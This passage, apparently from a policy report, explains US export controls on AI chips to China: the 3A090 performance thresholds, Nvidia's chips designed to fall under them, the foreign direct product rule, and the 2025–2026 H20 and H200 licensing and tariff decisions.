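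The group's charter also reportedly proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The lack of such a duty is one of the accord's biggest omissions, and imposing one would require statutory authority. BIS based its abandoned 2024 reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, but that act is set to expire on December 11, about seven weeks before the report is due.

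Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries," and he pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Those regulators also have enforcement powers, however, and the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while Clayton ran it. He has also argued that "the risk of not being first is high," because falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries.

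Two House Democrats doubted that the task force would achieve much. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public relations exercise.

### "Super intelligence" in official language

Executive Order 14434, also signed on September 29, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had called for the change a week earlier at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake." The order does not require agencies to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or presidential actions, so Executive Order 14409 and the chip rules keep their wording.

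The new term has no separate legal meaning for now. Section 3(a), printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives it the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition, in U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans, so an ordinary spam filter would probably qualify. The term can confuse readers because AI researchers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

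Private companies and individuals can keep saying "AI," since the order imposes no obligations on them. But Trump wrote on October 8 that the White House considered anyone using the old term "THE ENEMY," and on November 28 that SEC chairman Paul Atkins would soon make the new one mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not explain who would have to use it. Kommersant's *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию* cites Bloomberg's analysis that a binding requirement would probably need a formal SEC rule and could lead to First Amendment lawsuits.

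Section 3(b) is the part of the order that could matter legally. It gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and any matching amendments to other laws. The definition must reflect the capabilities that the order attributes to "today's frontier systems." If Congress used it to replace the current definition, laws that now cover all kinds of AI could cover only the most advanced models.

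The 60 days ended on November 28. As of November 29, no one had publicly confirmed that the adviser had sent the proposal. The order directs him to submit it to the president, not to Congress, and does not require anyone to publish it, so Trump may already have it.

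## How the rules decide which chips need a license

BIS mainly uses numerical limits on performance to decide which AI chips need an export license. The limits are set in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that lists controlled items. Anyone with a chip's specifications can calculate whether it exceeds them. Whether a chip above the limits needs a license then depends on the destination and on where the buyer has its headquarters.

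### The 2022 test and the chips designed around it

BIS released the first version of the entry on October 7, 2022, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and applied it to exports to China. The entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

- **Processing power.** The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so the multiplication puts both on one scale.
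- **Interconnect speed.** The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

The second condition reflects how developers train large models. They spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so a fast chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting.

Nvidia's A100, its leading data center chip of 2020, met both conditions, and so did its successor, the H100. But the entry covered only chips that met both, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. For Chinese customers it made the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also made the H800, which kept nearly all of the H100's processing power but had slower links than the H100's 900 gigabytes per second. The slower links cost the H800 some speed in large training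 runs, but engineers can recover part of it by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

A year later BIS concluded that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." Its second rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), came out on October 17, 2023 and took effect on November 17. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, BIS adopted performance density in place of interconnect speed. (In a reply to one commenter, BIS wrote that it had kept the transfer-rate test, but the control paragraphs it adopted contain no such test.)

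### The formulas and the thresholds

BIS also changed how exporters measure processing power. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining them, so two engineers could reach different totals for the same chip. BIS worked with its technical advisory committee on a replacement, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

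Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

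Data sheets often list a speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The formula uses the ordinary "dense" speed, which on Nvidia's recent chips is typically half the sparse speed, so using the sparse speed by mistake would double the TPP.

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count toward the applicable area, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by attaching silicon from an older process.

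The 2023 rule set these thresholds. A chip falls under a paragraph if it satisfies either of that paragraph's rows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | At least 2,400, below 4,800 | At least 1.6, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | At least 3.2, below 5.92 |

BIS has amended the entry several times since then. The National Law Review (2026) account of the November 2026 chip rule describes no change to these figures.

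The density limit prevents a buyer from avoiding the rules by replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a company designs a chip with a TPP of 1,600, a third of the main limit, on 270 square millimeters of silicon. Three of these chips have a combined TPP of 4,800 and a combined area of 810 square millimeters, close to the performance and size of one A100. Each small chip has a density of 5.93, so paragraph 3A090.a covers it despite its low TPP.

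### Working the numbers for Nvidia's chips

The table below applies the formulas to Nvidia's published specifications and, for the H20, to widely reported ones. It uses dense 8-bit speeds and the fastest version of the H100, the SXM. The B200, a Blackwell chip, combines two dies, and its area is an estimate.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
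|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 1,600 | About 22.5 | Covered | 3A090.a |

The A100's TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the chips they replaced in China, so the 2023 rule covered them when BIS removed the interconnect condition. The B200's TPP is seven and a half times the limit, and the error in its estimated area doesn't affect the result because a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is covered at any density.

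Nvidia built the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 minimum in the first row of 3A090.b. It exceeds the other row's minimum TPP of 1,600, but that row also requires a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is only 2.9. Its density is low because it has modest performance and a die as large as the H100's. With the same TPP on a die of 700 square millimeters, its density would be about 3.4, and 3A090.b would cover it.

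Nvidia could not have raised the H20's TPP much with a single die. A data center chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 falls outside the controls only if its density is below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. Standard lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can expose only about 858 square millimeters at once. A designer can join dies to get more area, which raises the permitted TPP, but two dies of the maximum size would allow only about 2,745. That is 16 percent more than the H20's TPP, with roughly twice the silicon.

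The formulas measure a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed matters most when a model answers users, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it produces text. The H20 was therefore competitive with the H100 for some of the work of running a finished model, though much weaker for training. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for China anyway, without changing the thresholds in 3A090.

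### Licenses, notices and exclusions

Exporters need a license to send a data center chip covered by paragraph 3A090.a to China or to other countries that the Export Administration Regulations list over national security, missile technology or an arms embargo, with exceptions for some close partners. Mondaq counts 43 countries in the groups to which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls in 2023. A chip going anywhere else also needs a license if the exporter knows that the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved license applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

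BIS treats the weaker chips in paragraph 3A090.b more leniently. Under a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, the seller notifies BIS before the first shipment to China and waits 25 days while officials decide whether to object. The exception does not cover military buyers or uses. In spring 2024, BIS created a separate exception that requires no notice for shipments to countries outside the embargoed group, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

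If a manufacturer neither designs nor markets a chip for data centers, as with chips for games and other consumer uses, 3A090 does not apply to it below a TPP of 4,800, whatever its performance density. The entry therefore covers a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,900 but not one with a TPP of 4,700, and the seller of the covered chip can use the notice procedure instead of applying for a license.

An exporter cannot avoid entry 3A090 by building the chip into a computer or circuit board, because a companion entry, 4A090, covers those products too. One commenter asked BIS to exempt a computer with a single controlled chip if nobody had put it there to evade the rules. BIS refused, because exporters could then use ordinary-looking computers to get around the chip control. Entry 4A090 covers general-purpose computers, so it does not apply to routers and switches.

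### Chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A Chinese company can also design its own chip and order it from a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Neither chip has to pass through the United States on its way to China. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some goods made abroad as subject to American export law because of the technology used to design or make them.

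The EAR defines a direct product as something "produced directly by the use of technology or software," as quoted in Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. The rule also covers goods from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of American technology. Advanced foundries rely on American design software and machines, so almost any AI chip they make can fall under the rule.

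Suppose a company in Shanghai orders a chip with a TPP of 5,000 from a foundry in Taiwan that uses American equipment. The chip meets 3A090.a, the foundry's equipment links it to American technology, and it is going to China. The foundry therefore needs a license from BIS, even though the designer, manufacturer and buyer are all foreign.

BIS created this version of the rule for advanced chips in October 2022 and applied it to shipments to China. In 2023 it added the wider group of countries, and shipments anywhere in the world for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The rule now applies to destinations worldwide. BIS kept that scope in November 2026 when it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR remains subject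 to it when installed in a foreign-made server.

Commenters warned in 2022 that many foreign manufacturers would break these rules unknowingly, because a company has to know about its own tools, its customer and the customer's customers. BIS agreed that the burden had grown and offered a certificate template that companies can use to tell others in their supply chain which rules might apply. The certificate helps honest manufacturers, but its reliability depends on the company that signs it.

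### Memory and chipmaking equipment

AI processors need memory that supplies data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Most HBM comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Until December 2024, US controls on AI hardware focused on processors, so a Chinese company that made its own processor could still buy HBM abroad unless another rule restricted the sale.

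On December 2, 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the entry as paragraph 3A090.c, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The paragraph covers memory products with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of area. Because most of the memory comes from South Korea, the control relies heavily on the foreign direct product rule.

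Controls on chipmaking equipment address a longer-term problem. If Chinese factories could make chips as good as the H100 in large numbers, a ban on selling the H100 would achieve little. BIS has restricted such factories in several ways:

- **Products for advanced factories.** Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to supply items subject to the EAR for making advanced chips in China. For processors, "advanced" means production processes of roughly 16 nanometers or below, a label for the manufacturing generation. The definition also includes advanced memory chips.
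- **Work by Americans.** American citizens and residents need a license to deliver, authorize the delivery of, or service certain foreign products for these factories. In 2023 BIS clarified that clerical work does not count.
- **Specific machines.** In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS revised its equipment controls. Mondaq saw an apparent attempt to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. In December 2024 BIS added eight control entries and revised another eight for memory, equipment and related software and technology, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

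One commenter pointed out that an American engineer could escape the restriction on individuals by giving up citizenship to work for a Chinese chipmaker. BIS replied that it has no authority over immigration and warned such engineers not to assume they could return to the United States.

The December 2024 package also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. BIS restricted sales of a short list of especially important machines to China as a whole. For most other types of controlled machine, it restricted sales to factories marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List. At the same time, BIS added 140 parties to the list and gave the Footnote 5 mark to 16 parties, including some already listed.

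A foreign machine can fall under these rules if it contains even one chip of American origin. BIS tells exporters to assume that chipmaking machines contain one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules touch virtually every such machine in the world. The license requirement is narrower in practice because BIS exempted exports from a list of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, the two main foreign suppliers, but not South Korea.

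### The presumption against unknown designs

A foundry knows how a chip is built but may not know what it is for. Designers send it the circuit layout, and another company may later combine several dies and memory into a finished product. A Chinese buyer could use a front company to order dies that appeared harmless.

In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat an order as a warning sign if the customer was headquartered in China or another embargoed country and the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The foundry then had to assume it probably needed a license unless further inquiry showed otherwise. This applied only if the foundry knew the relevant facts, so a customer could avoid it by hiding its ownership.

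On January 16, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which reversed the default for foundries and the companies that package and test their chips. When one of these companies exports a processor made at roughly the 16-nanometer generation or below, BIS presumes that it is a data center chip under 3A090.a. The exporter must overcome that presumption before treating the chip as uncontrolled.

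The exporter could do this by showing who designed the chip. An approved designer is one that BIS has vetted through an interagency committee and put on a public list. An authorized designer has not completed that process but meets criteria in the rule, which depend partly on where it is headquartered.

For chips from other designers, the exporter could rely on certain foundries and approved packaging companies to attest to the finished chip's characteristics, chiefly that it contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. A chip below that limit is unlikely to be a leading AI processor, since the H100 has 80 billion. A packaging company can also estimate a chip's transistor count much more easily than it can measure TPP from a design it did not create.

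In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. Designers that apply by then can count as authorized for another 180 days while BIS considers their applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

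The November 2026 rule, effective November 19, then narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. Exporters can no longer use the two routes based on the finished chip if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in certain countries. These are the countries in the EAR's national security, missile technology and arms embargo groups, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those cases, the designer generally has to be approved or authorized.

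Suppose a company in Singapore designs a phone processor with 15 billion transistors. Before the change, an approved packaging company could attest to the transistor count, and the chip would no longer be presumed to be an AI processor. Now the transistor count is not enough, so the designer has to obtain approval or its manufacturers have to treat the chip as controlled.

BIS also added a license requirement for manufacturers of certain advanced 3A090.a chips, regardless of destination, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers can qualify as authorized only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in a country from one of two EAR groups made up largely of US partners. Israel is in neither group, so the law firm expects Israeli designers of advanced chips to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already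 approved them.

The change makes it harder for a front company to get an AI chip made by describing it as a smaller chip. It also shifts work to BIS, which must now vet legitimate designers quickly enough to avoid delaying ordinary products. If approvals take months, much of the harm will fall on companies whose chips pose no risk.

### Redesign and aging thresholds

Critics of fixed thresholds argue that manufacturers can design chips to stay just within a published limit. Nvidia's record supports them. The company announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule, while BIS took a year to revise the rule to cover such chips. The H20 then came within 2 percent of a threshold in the revised test.

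Fixed thresholds also become outdated as chips and software improve. The main limit of 4,800 is close to the performance of the A100, a chip from 2020. Every later flagship exceeds it by more, so BIS does not have to change the limit to keep covering the fastest processors. But a gaming chip that falls well below 4,800 in one generation may pass it in the next, even though its buyers still want it for games. Meanwhile, better software lets developers do more with the chips that remain legal, so the limit may become less effective at holding back Chinese developers even if the hardware stays the same.

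BIS responded in 2023 by making the test harder to design around and continuing to revise it. The density limit stopped companies from dividing one powerful chip into smaller ones, and the notice procedure lets officials examine some weaker chips before they reach China. BIS also asked the public for better ways to separate AI chips from consumer products. At the time, the press expected updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

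BIS has updated the rules often since then, mostly by adding new controls around the 2023 thresholds. Those thresholds covered the A800 and H800 but did not cover the H20, whose main advantage was its memory. BIS could add memory bandwidth to the test, but that would give engineers another published number to design around.

BIS can also require a license for a chip below the thresholds by notifying the manufacturer directly, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Such notices make the published limits less useful to companies, which may spend months designing a chip that complies with 3A090 and then learn that they need a license to sell it. Fixed limits are still easier to apply than a general ban on chips "useful for advanced AI," because exporters would have to guess which chips the ban covered.

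## Licenses for chips sold to China

The main performance limits in entry 3A090 date from October 2023, but BIS has since used licensing to make several changes to which chips American companies can sell to China. It first required a license for a chip below the limits, and later agreed to consider licenses for chips far above them. In nine months, the US went from blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 to allowing sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing performance.

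### The H20 letter and its reversal

From October 2022, BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for sending covered chips to China. Nvidia therefore focused on chips that needed no license, the last of which was the H20.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, and that officials were worried about Chinese supercomputers. The requirement therefore targeted the H20's fast memory. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Senate testimony by former National Security Council official David Feith, also singled out this feature. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supply contracts it could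 no longer use.

The license requirement stayed in place, but in July officials assured Nvidia that they would grant the licenses. In August, newspapers reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump confirmed the arrangement and said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15 percent but had not published a regulation requiring it.

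The 15 percent share turned out to be worth little. Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so 15 percent would be about $7.5 million.

### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same total processing performance (TPP), which is more than three times the main limit in 3A090.

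The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision with a final rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule kept the existing limits but changed how officials decide license applications. For exports to China and Macau, BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, and it can still refuse any of them.

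The table applies both ceilings to four chips, using the manufacturers' specifications. The last column shows whether a chip falls within the performance ranges of the 25 percent tariff that Trump imposed at the same time.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | License review for China | Within the tariff's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case | Yes |
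| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumption of denial | No |

The H200 passes both tests easily, and the B200 fails both. The MI325X is less than 1 percent below the TPP ceiling, which suggests that BIS set the ceiling just high enough to include it.

Meeting the ceilings is not enough. The applicant also has to certify, with supporting data, that the sale meets these conditions:

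- The sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau will total no more than 50 percent of what American customers have received for use in the United States, measured in aggregate TPP.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and no party on the Entity List will have remote access to them.
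- The buyer has physical security and screens its own customers. The applicant must describe both to BIS and list any cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone BIS does not know about, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory will test every shipment in the United States before export.

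The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee. It checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed against the application. It may test a sample of its own choosing from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

The volume cap is looser than it looks because it counts all units of a product shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had delivered one million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China, even if Americans had since moved on to newer chips. Each product also has its own cap.

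Under the cap, a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero because it would have no American sales. This would apply even to a version of the B200 with one die instead of two, whose TPP of about 18,000 and bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second would be below both ceilings. BIS's summary of the rule also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

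The rule covers only exports from the United States. A direct shipment from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a sale to a Chinese company's data center in a third country.

The testing is probably the most reliable of these safeguards because it takes place in the United States before the chips are exported. It can show that a chip is an H200, but not who will use it. To learn who will use it, BIS depends largely on the Chinese buyer's account of its security and customers. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications, but this is much harder to do inside a data center in China.

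### The tariff on chips passing through

On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026). It puts a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

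The proclamation never mentions sales to China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains the connection. The duty applies only within two ranges of performance:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which fits the MI325X

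Even within those ranges, the proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and public agencies, so it applies mainly to chips that will be re-exported.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia brings chips for Chinese customers to the United States for the required test. Nvidia pays the duty when the chips enter and then exports them under its license. On a chip with a declared value of $30,000, the duty would be $7,500. Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund called drawback, but the White House ruled that out for this tariff.

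The tariff does not cover every chip that the licensing rule allows. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory is too slow to fall within the tariff's first range. Nvidia could apply for a license to sell H100s to China and, if it got one, would not owe this duty.

### May the government charge for a license?

A direct charge faces two legal obstacles. ECRA prohibits any fee in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)), and the Export Clause of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

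The government may charge exporters for services they use. But in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a harbor charge on exports was an unconstitutional tax because it depended on the cargo's value, not on the exporter's use of the harbor. The 15 percent share has the same defect, since reviewing an application costs BIS about the same whether the company then sells $1 million or $1 billion worth of chips.

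The government could have defended the share by arguing that it was not a tax, because Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it. It could also have argued that ECRA only prohibits fees for handling an application, whereas this payment came out of later sales. Neither argument is very convincing if the companies could not have obtained licenses without agreeing. However, the two companies were best placed to sue, and they wanted the licenses.

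The tariff avoids most of this problem. Nvidia owes the money when a chip enters the United States, so the charge is formally a tax on imports rather than a tax on exports or a fee for a license. The president also has firmer authority to collect it. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that section 232 allowed the president to charge license fees on imported oil.

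A challenger could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, since it applies mainly to chips that are about to leave the country. Trump had announced a 25 percent fee on these sales five weeks earlier, and White & Case notes that the tariff matches that aim. The government could reply that a chip made in Taiwan does not become an American export because it stops at an American laboratory, and that the duty is payable whether or not the chip reaches China.

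The national security finding is another weak point. According to the proclamation, the United States fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and depends on foreign suppliers. A duty on chips that Americans will not use does little to change that. But courts usually defer to presidents on what threatens national security, so the tariff is legally much safer than the 15 percent share was.

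### What the United States licensed and what reached China

On February 24, 2026, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July, Reuters reported further approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips. One of the buyers was a unit of ZTE, a telecommunications company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking American sanctions on Iran.

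Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The South China Morning Post quotes a more precise version, "very few shipments against licenses," which means that shipments were small compared with what BIS had approved. Kessler's remark is good evidence that few chips had arrived by mid-July, but it does not show that BIS was licensing few of them.

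The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. In his prepared testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) had criticized earlier administrations because "licenses were being rubber-stamped." If the report is right, that pressure is hard to reconcile with his criticism, although a quick decision is not always careless.

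By then the Chinese government was limiting shipments more than the American one. In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent bring in their first H200s under case-by-case import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That condition fits the January rule if the chips stay in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. A Chinese buyer would still face a presumption of denial for chips sent to a third country.

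In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips in recent months.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed data center products from its Hopper generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on October 25. That figure covers all licensed Hopper products, not only the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

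The November figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion in sales would equal 80,000 chips, while the 600,000 chips Reuters reported would cost $18 billion. Shipments before the quarter were tiny, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the Reuters number is too high. The sales figure also implies that the 25% tariff raised roughly $600 million at most, assuming every product sold that quarter was an H200.

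The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia pushed for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed. It also reports that the company is setting up a board committee on national security and export controls.

### Do sales create dependence or add capacity?

Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A company that moves to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, has to rewrite and retest much of that work. If it can buy H200s, it has less reason to switch, and Huawei gets less money and fewer users to help improve its products. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their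 Chinese competitors. When BIS issued the January rule, Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," according to the agency.

Opponents respond that whoever owns a chip can use it to train models. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told a House hearing in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). After Kessler's testimony, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank where Pottinger runs the China program, argued in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that small volumes are dangerous too. Members of Congress have also introduced bills to block such sales.

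The size of the licenses supports the opponents' argument. With its reported allowance of 100,000 chips, one company could complete a training run at the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting order in about a month. With the 10,000 chips that several companies actually received, the same run would take about ten months. Those chips are still useful, particularly for smaller models and for serving customers, but they are far fewer than the American licenses allowed.

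The effect of selling H200s to China depends largely on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to them. If Chinese chipmakers have trouble finding buyers, each H200 takes a sale from them, and the argument about dependence has some merit. If they can already sell everything they make, each H200 adds to China's total computing power. The second case seems closer to the truth in 2026, because Chinese companies needed more and more computing power and their government was already steering them toward domestic chips.

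Another problem with the dependence argument is that it requires selling China enough chips to train many models. A few thousand would not keep a whole industry on CUDA, though a few hundred thousand might. Washington could stop licensing new sales if relations got worse, but the chips already delivered would keep working.

The argument also assumes that Beijing will let its companies become dependent on American chips. According to a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outmaneuvering the American strategy. China's 2026 import limits mostly supported his claim. The Chinese government let in enough H200s to help some of its leading developers and kept the rest of the market for domestic chipmakers. This is close to the worst combination for the United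 States, because American chips add to China's capacity without doing much to hold back Huawei.

Trump suggested in November that the US could allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). By then, Blackwell would probably be at least two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, as the H200 is now. But the Blackwell B200 has more than twice the processing performance of an H200, so a policy of selling China older chips would still give it more powerful ones every few years.

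## Third countries and overseas data centers

A Chinese company that cannot get a license for an advanced chip may still be able to obtain or use one through another country. A buyer in Malaysia or Singapore can resell the chip to China, which is illegal without a license, or keep it in a local data center and rent its computing power to the Chinese company over a network. For years, American rules did not clearly prohibit the second arrangement, known as remote access. In January 2025 BIS adopted worldwide quotas that would have limited how many chips most countries could buy, but the Trump administration never enforced them. A narrower rule on resale and remote access took effect on November 19, 2026.

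### Resale and rental

As BIS tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import figures alone do not show how many of these chips went on to China and how many stayed in local data centers that serve Chinese customers.

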